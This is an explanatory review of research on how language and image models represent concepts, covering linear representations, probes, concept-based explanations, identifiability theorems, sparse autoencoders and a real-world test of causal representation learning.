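| Simulation | Among unembeddings | Among embeddings | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 concepts, everything included | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, some contexts missing | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some contexts and combinations missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
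| 12 concepts, some contexts and combinations missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The team suspects that the larger models needed more training, or that the missing combinations introduced extra zero probabilities that made the vectors less aligned.

They then tested LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model. They took sentences and their translations from books in four language pairs, such as French and Spanish, and averaged the differences between the context embeddings to get a direction for each pair. They compared these with token directions for 27 concepts defined by word pairs, including gender, plurals and the same language pairs. The French–Spanish context direction was more similar to the matching token direction than to unrelated ones, but it was also close to those for other language pairs.

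A second test used sentences that differ in only a word or two, such as ones saying that a table is too "wide" or too "narrow" for a doorway. The average similarity between context and token directions was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for the rest. Matching pairs aligned better, as the theory predicts, but their average similarity was still close to zero, the value for perpendicular directions.

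The test material may be part of the cause. One German sentence in the collection means "I hate the pleasure drives", while its Spanish counterpart means "I don't like going out by car", so the pair differs in more than language. The team also notes that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension. Other work from the group allows for this by treating concepts as affine subspaces.

### Concepts with many values

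Most concepts are not binary, and most words do not reveal every concept behind them. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop both assumptions. Their concepts can take any finite number of values and depend on each other in any way, and several combinations can produce the same text. They show that the embedding is approximately

λ(x) ≈ A·[ln P(c | x)] + b,

where the brackets hold one entry for each combination c of concept values. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all contexts. The embedding is thus a linear function of the log-probabilities that a reader could assign to the concepts after seeing the context. When two contexts differ only in one binary concept, the formula reduces to a single direction, but a concept with more values can need several.

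The result requires that the token vectors vary enough to span the whole space, and that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. The tokens used in the proof must also imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. This last condition keeps the error small, but it may also weaken the signal, because the proof builds A from the differences between those probabilities.

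Liu and colleagues tested Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models with the same 27 concepts. For each concept, they compared the direction between paired words with the weights of a linear probe. As the theory predicts, each probe aligned much more closely with its own concept's direction than with those of other concepts. However, the team trained each probe on the same word pairs that defined the direction, so some agreement was to be expected.

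Merullo and colleagues reported in 2025 that linear representations of factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital, formed consistently only when the related items appeared together often enough in the training text. A theory that assumes a model has learned probabilities perfectly cannot predict that threshold.

Numbers and days of the week raise a different problem, because several studies have found that models represent them on circles or helices. If the digits 0 to 9 lie evenly around a circle, the step from 0 to 1 points in the opposite direction to the step from 5 to 6. "One more" then has no single direction, although a linear method can still read the digit from the two coordinates of the circle. The theorems about binary concepts still hold, since two points always lie on a line, but these findings limit the range of concepts they cover.

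In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined such shapes in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters as the models solved two-digit sums and products. They looked for concepts such as digits and carries at five layers of each model. A linear method could detect the concept in 89% of 1,620 cases. In 338 cases the evidence strongly favoured one shape, which was always either a torus or a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value). The candidates included a straight line, but it was never favoured.

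The same study shows that a successful probe establishes little. The team removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shapes again. By their criterion, 81% of 1,330 shapes came from a related concept rather than the probed one. For instance, the last digit of 23 × 17 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit may be detecting the partial product. The team also altered the activations to see whether the answer changed. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test.

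### Recalling facts by association

*Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) examines how a transformer might use tokens that encode concepts in this way to find an answer. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but with "Chicago" if the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago. LLaMA-2-7B gave the same wrong output after eight repetitions of the statement. On a dataset of 21,919 factual prompts, adding "Do not think of" and a false answer made the models prefer that answer more often, and repetition strengthened the effect. A related word could also mislead the models, such as "France" when the false answer was "French", so they were not merely copying.

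The team explains this with a task called latent concept association. Each token stands for a string of binary concepts, and the model must recover a target token from a context of tokens that resemble it. Tokens that share more concepts with the target appear more often in the context, but the target itself does not appear. The team proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task. Its attention step averages the token vectors, which in effect counts the tokens. The value matrix then adds one to each candidate's score for every token in the context that differs from it in exactly one concept.

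With three concepts and the context 110, 101, 011, the candidate 111 gets three points, while 100, 010 and 001 get two each, so the model correctly recalls 111. Adding 000 twice raises 100, 010 and 001 to four points each, so 111 loses even though it still has three points. Repeated mentions of Chicago displace Paris in much the same way.

Trained networks came close to this construction. When the team replaced the networks' value matrices with the constructed one, accuracy did not fall significantly. The value matrix matters because the target, 111, does not appear in the context. A model that scored each candidate only by how often it appeared there would give 111 a score of zero.

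When the trained token vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, the inner product of two different tokens fell roughly linearly with the number of concepts on which they differed, D, following b − aD. A token's inner product with itself was b₀, which is larger than the value b that this line gives at D = 0. If the two were equal, all steering vectors for one concept would be parallel, and those for different concepts would be perpendicular. Because b₀ is larger, the formula gives a cosine similarity of a/(a + b₀ − b), which is less than 1, for two steering vectors that represent the same concept but come from word pairs with no word in common. These vectors are only partly aligned because each token's vector has a component specific to that token in addition to those for its concepts.

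The task ignores word order, so it cannot represent what "not" negates, and the transformer has only one layer. The language models in the experiments are also small and old by current standards. Even among these, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions handled "not" somewhat better than the original. Jiang and colleagues suspect that larger models can still be manipulated this way but are harder to mislead.

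### What training recovers

A more general theory covers image networks and other models as well. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, argue that many training methods learn from the association between an input X and some variable A that comes with it. A could be a label, a cropped copy of an image or a neighbour in a graph. They call A the context, in a wider sense than the text before a token. The association defines an operator T that turns a function g of A into a function of the input:

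(Tg)(x) = E[g(A) | x].

If there are finitely many inputs and values of A, T is a matrix. In general, T has singular values as a matrix does. They lie between 0 and 1, and each comes with a singular function of the input. A large singular value means that A and that function are closely related. Suppose A is a label with two equally common classes, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Let g be +1 for one label and −1 for the other. The expected value of g is +0.8 for inputs that truly belong to the first class and −0.8 for the rest. The true class, coded as +1 or −1, is therefore a singular function with singular value 0.8.

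Zhai and colleagues prove that, under several common training objectives, the best d-dimensional representation spans the same space as the top d singular functions, excluding the constant function. Some objectives first reweight the operator, for instance towards larger classes. The result resembles principal component analysis, which summarizes a table of data by the few directions that preserve most of its variation.

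The theorem also explains why linear probes can succeed at tasks the model was never trained on. A task is compatible with the context if it depends mainly on singular functions with large singular values. Under a condition on those values, no other representation of the same size gives linear probes a smaller worst-case error on compatible tasks. This guarantee doesn't cover incompatible tasks, so a probe may fail to find a concept because the training signal had little to do with that concept.

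To test the theory, the team trained networks on a small table of measurements of abalone, a shellfish, using similar animals as the context. The learned 128-dimensional representation closely matched the exact functions, with a correlation measure of up to 0.9. Networks beyond a certain width or depth matched them less well, which the team attributes to harder optimization. They infer that making a model larger brings diminishing returns once it has captured the top functions, and that further progress needs better contexts. One small table is weak evidence for a claim about large language models, and the theory ignores the effects of architecture and assumes that training reaches the optimum.

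Recovering a span does not determine the individual coordinates. Any invertible mixture of them spans the same space and works equally well for a linear probe, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. In *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025), including Ravikumar, recover the individual functions in order of importance. They assume that all the singular values differ, and even then they can determine each function only up to its sign.

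One of their methods, joint nesting, adds up the training losses for the first coordinate alone, the first two, the first three and so on. The first coordinate must then be the best single coordinate, and each later one the best addition to those before it. The other method, Rayleigh–Ritz, works on a trained model. Suppose the true functions μ₁ and μ₂ have importance 0.9 and 0.5, and a model has learned the mixtures (μ₁ + μ₂)/√2 and (μ₁ − μ₂)/√2. Measuring how the operator acts on these two coordinates gives a matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, and its eigenvectors give the combinations of the coordinates that recover μ₁ and μ₂. If both functions had importance 0.7, the off-diagonal entries would be zero, and nothing would single out one pair of coordinates.

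On synthetic problems with known answers, neither method was always better. In one test with four functions to recover, a contrastive training loss had an average squared error of 0.077 with nesting and 0.222 with Rayleigh–Ritz. Guessing zero everywhere would give an error of 1. With VICReg, another common loss, the error was 0.844 with nesting and 0.397 with Rayleigh–Ritz. On image datasets, users can use the recovered importance scores to keep only the leading coordinates, which saves storage and computation but loses some accuracy.

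A unique coordinate may still not be a concept that people would recognize, because the recovered functions are uncorrelated with each other across the data, while many human concepts are correlated. If royalty and gender are correlated in a body of text, at most one of them can be among these functions.

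## Finding a model's concepts and knowing they are not arbitrary

Because a network's coordinates need not match any concept that people recognize, researchers have to search the representation for concepts. The search will always return something, so they need to check whether the concepts account for the model's decisions and whether a different set would have fitted just as well. Ravikumar and his co-authors studied the first question in 2019 and the second from 2022 on.

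### How much a set of concepts explains

People usually explain a decision by grouping similar cases under a concept, and they seldom think in pixels. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore look for concepts that are both recognizable and sufficient. Earlier methods could show that a model was sensitive to a concept, but ten such concepts might still leave most of its decisions unexplained. The team's completeness score measures how much of a model's accuracy above chance the concepts alone can recover:

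completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (model accuracy − chance).

If the model is right 90% of the time, guessing 10% and a prediction from the concepts 70%, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

To measure the accuracy from concepts alone, the team treats each concept as a direction in one layer of the model. It splits the input into parts, such as image patches or runs of ten words, takes the inner product of each part's representation with each concept direction, and sets small values to zero. A small extra network turns these numbers back into a full representation, and the model's remaining layers use it to make the prediction. The score counts correct labels, not agreement with the model, so a set of concepts could score 1 and still lead to different mistakes from the model's.

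Completeness is a score for a set of concepts, and it can be hard to divide among them. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of m independent yes/no concepts are present, each with probability ½. Someone who knows all but one of them can only guess the output, so every incomplete set scores 0 and the full set scores 1. ConceptSHAP gives each concept its Shapley value, which is the average amount it raises the score over all orders of adding the concepts. Only the last concept added raises the score, and each is last equally often, so each gets 1/m. A method that scored each concept alone would give them all 0.

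The same paper proposes finding concepts by searching for directions from which the model's upper layers can predict the correct label. The method also rewards directions that lie close to their nearest patches, so that people can recognize what the patches share, and penalizes directions that resemble one another.

The team tested this on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours, where the labels depended on only five kinds. Twenty people, eight for each method, looked at the ten patches nearest to each discovered concept and named the shape the patches had in common. With the team's method, they identified all five relevant shapes. With four alternatives, including standard clustering and principal component analysis, they identified an average of 2.75 to 3.9. People mostly agreed about what the alternatives showed, so those concepts were coherent enough, but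 they missed some of the relevant shapes.

On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the search returned 53 distinct concepts. One was grass, which counted towards squirrel, rabbit and bobcat, so the network was partly recognizing the background. On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. When the team added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review, the average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for the most negative concept and rose to 0.678 for the most positive. The model does respond to such phrases, but a sentiment classifier would react to "wasting my time" no matter how the phrase was found.

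### Concepts that are not directions

Yeh and colleagues assume that a concept is a direction, as does the most popular earlier method, the concept activation vector. That method trains a linear classifier to separate representations with the concept from those without it, takes the classifier's direction v, and measures how fast the output f rises along it, ∇f·v/‖v‖. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, allow the concept to be any smooth function g of the representation x. In practice, g is a copy of the model fine-tuned to predict the concept. If x were a single number, the chain rule would give the effect of the concept on the output as (df/dx)/(dg/dx). For a vector, the formula becomes

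CG(x) = ∇g(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖².

For small changes, this is how much the output rises when x takes the shortest step that raises the concept by one unit.

A linear method can miss a concept. Suppose a layer stores one number x, distributed symmetrically around zero, the concept is x², and the output equals the concept. The best straight-line fit of x² against x is flat, so the linear method finds no direction. Concept Gradient gives the right answer, 2x·2x/(2x)² = 1, everywhere except at x = 0.

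The older formula can rank even linear concepts wrongly. In an example from the paper, the output is 0.1c₀ + c₁, so c₁ matters ten times as much as c₀. A hidden layer stores c₀ divided by 100 and c₁ unchanged. In that layer, the older formula gives 10 for c₀ and 1 for c₁, which reverses the order, while Concept Gradient gives 0.1 and 1. Bai and colleagues found that such extreme scaling hardly mattered in a trained network.

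They tested Concept Gradient on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, such as bill shape. Its 30 highest-ranked attributes included 98% of those a bird had, while the linear method's top 30 included 61% to 73%, depending on the network. These figures show how well each method explains the network only if the network used the attributes the bird had, and it may not have.

Scoring all the concepts together reduced the 98% to 31%. A second example in the paper suggests why. Let the output be x₀ + x₁, with concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Scored separately, both concepts get about 1. Scored together, c₀ gets −9 and c₁ gets 10, because the output equals 10c₁ − 9c₀. Both scores for c₀ are correct derivatives, but the separate score uses the shortest step in x that raises c₀, while the joint score also requires c₁ to stay fixed. A concept's importance therefore depends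 on which other concepts are in the list, so it is a serious problem if the list is arbitrary.

### When data determine hidden variables

Statisticians would call the concepts latent variables and ask whether they are identifiable. In general, they are not. For example, if two independent latent variables each follow the standard bell curve, rotating the pair by any angle gives two independent variables that follow the same curve, so no amount of data can show which pair produced the observations.

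Earlier proofs of identifiability often relied on auxiliary information, a second observed variable that influences the latent ones. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) proves that the latent variables can be recovered from the data alone, up to an affine map, which can mix, stretch and shift them. Under further assumptions, they can be recovered up to their order and scale.

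In causal representation learning, the latent variables can cause one another. NOTEARS looks for causal links between measured variables, but here the variables must themselves be inferred from observations such as the pixels of an image. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2023) assumes linear causal relations with Gaussian noise, but the mixing that turns the variables into observations can be almost any one-to-one function. Given data from one intervention on each latent variable, the paper's method can recover both the variables and the causal graph.

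One intervention per variable is a demanding requirement. Nobody knows how many latent variables lie behind ordinary photographs or text, and some, such as psychological traits, may be impossible to manipulate.

### Concepts as slices of a latent space

In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues assume that the data X come from latent variables Z through an unknown one-to-one function, but they try to recover only the few concepts someone cares about rather than all of Z. A simple concept is a direction a in the space of Z, and its value for a given input is a·Z. The inputs with redness b, for example, are those whose Z lies on the flat slice, or affine subspace, where a·Z = b. A compound concept such as "small and dark red" imposes several such equations at once, which together also define an affine subspace.

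The data consist of one unfiltered collection and several filtered ones, such as pictures chosen for being dark red. Filtering is easier than intervening because it only requires selecting from existing data. The person filtering perceives the concept with Gaussian noise, so an input's chance of selection falls smoothly as its concept value moves away from the target value b.

A case with one concept shows how recovery works. Write v for the concept's value, set the noise variance to 1, and filter once around b = 0 and once around b = 2. Comparing each filtered collection with the unfiltered one gives the log-ratios

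−v²/2 and −(v − 2)²/2, each plus a constant.

The distribution of the unfiltered data, which may be very complicated, has cancelled out. The first ratio alone cannot separate v from −v. Subtracting it from the second leaves 2v plus a constant, which determines v up to scale and shift. Identifying one concept therefore takes three collections of data, one unfiltered and two filtered.

The theorem generalizes this to n concepts and n + 2 collections. Learning five concepts in a space of 1,000 latent dimensions takes about seven collections, whereas causal representation learning would typically need about 1,000. The concept directions must be linearly independent, the filter values must vary enough, and for every ordered pair of concepts, some collection must filter on the first but not the second. If every red object in the data were large and every large object were red, nothing could separate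 the two concepts. The method does not require knowing which concepts each collection filters on. It does not determine the angles between concepts or anything outside the chosen concepts.

Rajendran and colleagues report three tests:

- *Synthetic data.* A network trained to tell filtered from unfiltered samples recovered two to four concepts from spaces of three to eight dimensions. The average correlations with the true values were between 0.86 and 0.98.
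- *CLIP.* This model learns to match images with captions, and a caption acts somewhat like a filter. Along a direction for shape, cubes averaged 8.2, cylinders 2.9, balls −3.6 and ellipsoids −11.8, with modest spread. The theory predicts that two models should agree on such values up to scale and shift. For two versions of CLIP the correlation was 0.95 for shape but only 0.53 for size. The team found the directions with labelled examples, and it says that the theory does not explain CLIP's behaviour because CLIP's training objective is different.
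- *A language model.* Inference-Time Intervention steers a model towards truthful answers by adding the average difference between its representations of true and false answers. The team argues that averaging works because incidental differences cancel. It then gave more weight to training examples that resembled the current question. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, LLaMA with 7 billion parameters scored 25.7% unaided, 28.8% with the original method and 29.5% with the new one. That last figure has an error of about two points, and the new method altered the model's other predictions more.

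The language model test is therefore weak evidence for the weighting, and it assumes that the model has already learned a linear representation of truthfulness. Only the synthetic test checks the theorem's procedure.

### Two explanations of the same features

Filtered collections provide some supervision, but many popular tools extract concepts from a model's representations without any. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) call these representations features and describe such a tool as a guess at how hidden concepts generated them. The guess consists of a distribution of concepts and a mixing rule that turns concepts into features.

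Their smallest example has two features, u and v, each of which occurs half the time:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| How common the concepts are | a: ¾, b: ¼ | c: ½, d: ½ |
| What they produce | a gives u with probability ⅔, otherwise v; b always gives v | c always gives u; d always gives v |
| Chance of u | ¾ × ⅔ = ½ | ½ |
| Concept inferred from v | a or b, equally likely | d, for certain |

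The two models predict exactly the same features, so more data cannot distinguish them. Yet v means something different in each, and relabelling the concepts does not remove the difference. In the first model, part of the variation comes from noise in how concepts produce features, while in the second all of it comes from the concepts.

To rule out such cases, one has to restrict the models under consideration. The intersection theorem says how much restriction is enough. Suppose that two models from the same class produce the same features. Under the theorem's conditions, a one-to-one translation turns the concepts of one into those of the other. This translation has to pass two tests: the translated concepts must still have a distribution that the class allows, and the mixing rule must still be an allowed one after the translation. If T(Q) is the set of translations that pass the first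 test, T(K) the set that pass the second, and G the set of harmless changes, then the concepts are identifiable up to those changes whenever

T(Q) ∩ T(K) ⊆ G.

One condition is that all the mixing rules in the class share the same noise step. The example above violates this condition because only one of its two models is noisy.

The two bell curves illustrate the theorem. If the mixing is linear, the second test allows every invertible linear translation. Requiring independent concepts with equal variance leaves only rotations and reflections. If at most one concept follows a bell curve, the only translations left reorder the concepts or flip their signs. The theorem thus recovers a classic 1994 result in a few steps.

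Sparse autoencoders, probably the most widely used of these tools, also assume linear mixing, with each representation a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If at most s directions are active at a time, the dictionary is identifiable up to order and scale when every 2s of its directions are linearly independent and every combination of s directions can occur. The independence condition ensures that no point has two different sparse descriptions, because subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero.

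For instance, suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane. If s = 1, all the data lie on three lines, which are visible on a plot. If s = 2, any two of the directions can produce any point in the plane, and the condition fails because four directions in a plane are never linearly independent.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce this condition, although one can check for it after training. Squires and Ravikumar note that the same autoencoder trained on the same data can return very different features from different random seeds (Leask and colleagues, 2025; Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Anyone who steers a model by turning up "the same" concept from different runs may therefore be making a different change each time. The theorem does not explain why two runs differ. Both dictionaries may fit the data equally well, or there may be a single best dictionary that training did not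 reach.

### Predicting conditions nobody has observed

Two models can agree on every condition in the data and still disagree about a new one. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, with Squires and Ravikumar among the co-authors, study when this is impossible. In their models, a condition such as a drug treatment changes the distribution of the hidden concepts, and the concepts produce the observations by a rule that stays the same. The central quantity is the change in a concept's log-probability between a condition a and a reference condition a₀:

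Δ(c) = ln p(c | a) − ln p(c | a₀).

The team proves that agreement on the observed conditions extends to a new condition if, apart from a normalizing constant, Δ depends linearly on a known description of the condition, and if the new description is a weighted sum of observed ones with weights that sum to one. Without further assumptions, agreement on the observed conditions implies nothing about a new one, because a model could behave arbitrarily there without affecting its fit elsewhere.

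If two drugs do not interact, meaning that their effects on Δ add up, then the results for no treatment and for each drug alone determine the result for both together. With no treatment written as (0, 0), the single drugs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both drugs as (1, 1), this follows from (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0). Interactions require more data. If ten drugs interact only in pairs, 56 conditions (no treatment, the 10 single drugs and the 45 pairs) determine all 1,024 combinations. But none of the 56 could reveal an interaction among three drugs, so the assumption that drugs interact only in pairs needs support from elsewhere.

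### Comparison with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer existing networks. Its researchers look for features and for circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a step of the computation. They test them by changing a feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, another version of the 2024 paper by Rajendran and colleagues, contrasts this empirical work with causal representation learning, which starts from a model whose parts are provably recoverable. The paper presents its own theory as a bridge between the two.

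Interventions can test whether a particular network uses a feature, which identifiability theorems do not address. But a successful intervention does not show that the feature is the only one that would work. Two dictionaries from different random seeds might both contain directions that change the output as predicted. Song and colleagues share this concern, and argue in a 2025 position paper that mechanistic interpretability should prioritize the consistency of sparse autoencoder features. The effect of raising a concept also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed, as in the example with scores of 1 and −9.

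Mechanistic interpretability has the advantage that its methods run on real language models, where researchers can see when an intervention fails. Most of the theorems above have had only small tests, often on data simulated to satisfy their assumptions.

### A test on a real system

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested several methods on a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizers between them. Five settings control the images: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarizers. The experimenters know these settings, so they can check whether a method recovers them. A simple model trained with the known settings could predict all five from the images, so the images contained enough information to recover them.

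One method, by Buchholz and colleagues, received 60,000 images from six environments. On simulated images of the tunnel, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.891 with the true settings. On real images, the average correlation was 0.285, and five random starts produced vastly different causal graphs. The other methods also failed to recover the settings consistently, and most failed even on the simulated data.

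The main difference between the real and simulated images was noise from the flickering light and the sensors. The method's implementation assumes noise-free mixing. Its theory allows noise that is simply added to the image, but the tunnel's noise is more complicated. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method has to detect subtle effects of interventions, which noise may hide. Their test did not check the assumptions about causal structure, since they chose that structure themselves.

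The result supports a general objection to this line of work. The theorems describe what unlimited data would determine if the assumptions were exactly true, but users have finite data and often cannot check the assumptions. A proof that only one answer fits does not show how far off their estimate is, or what happens when no model in the class is right. Squires and Ravikumar list the latter as an open problem.

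Giving up the theorems would not remove the assumptions, however. A sparse autoencoder relies on linear mixing and sparse concepts whether or not its user says so. Squires and Ravikumar offer their framework partly as a way to make such assumptions explicit. Because Buchholz and colleagues had stated that they assumed noise-free mixing, Gamella and colleagues knew to compare the real images from the tunnel with noise-free ones, and could trace the failure to that assumption.
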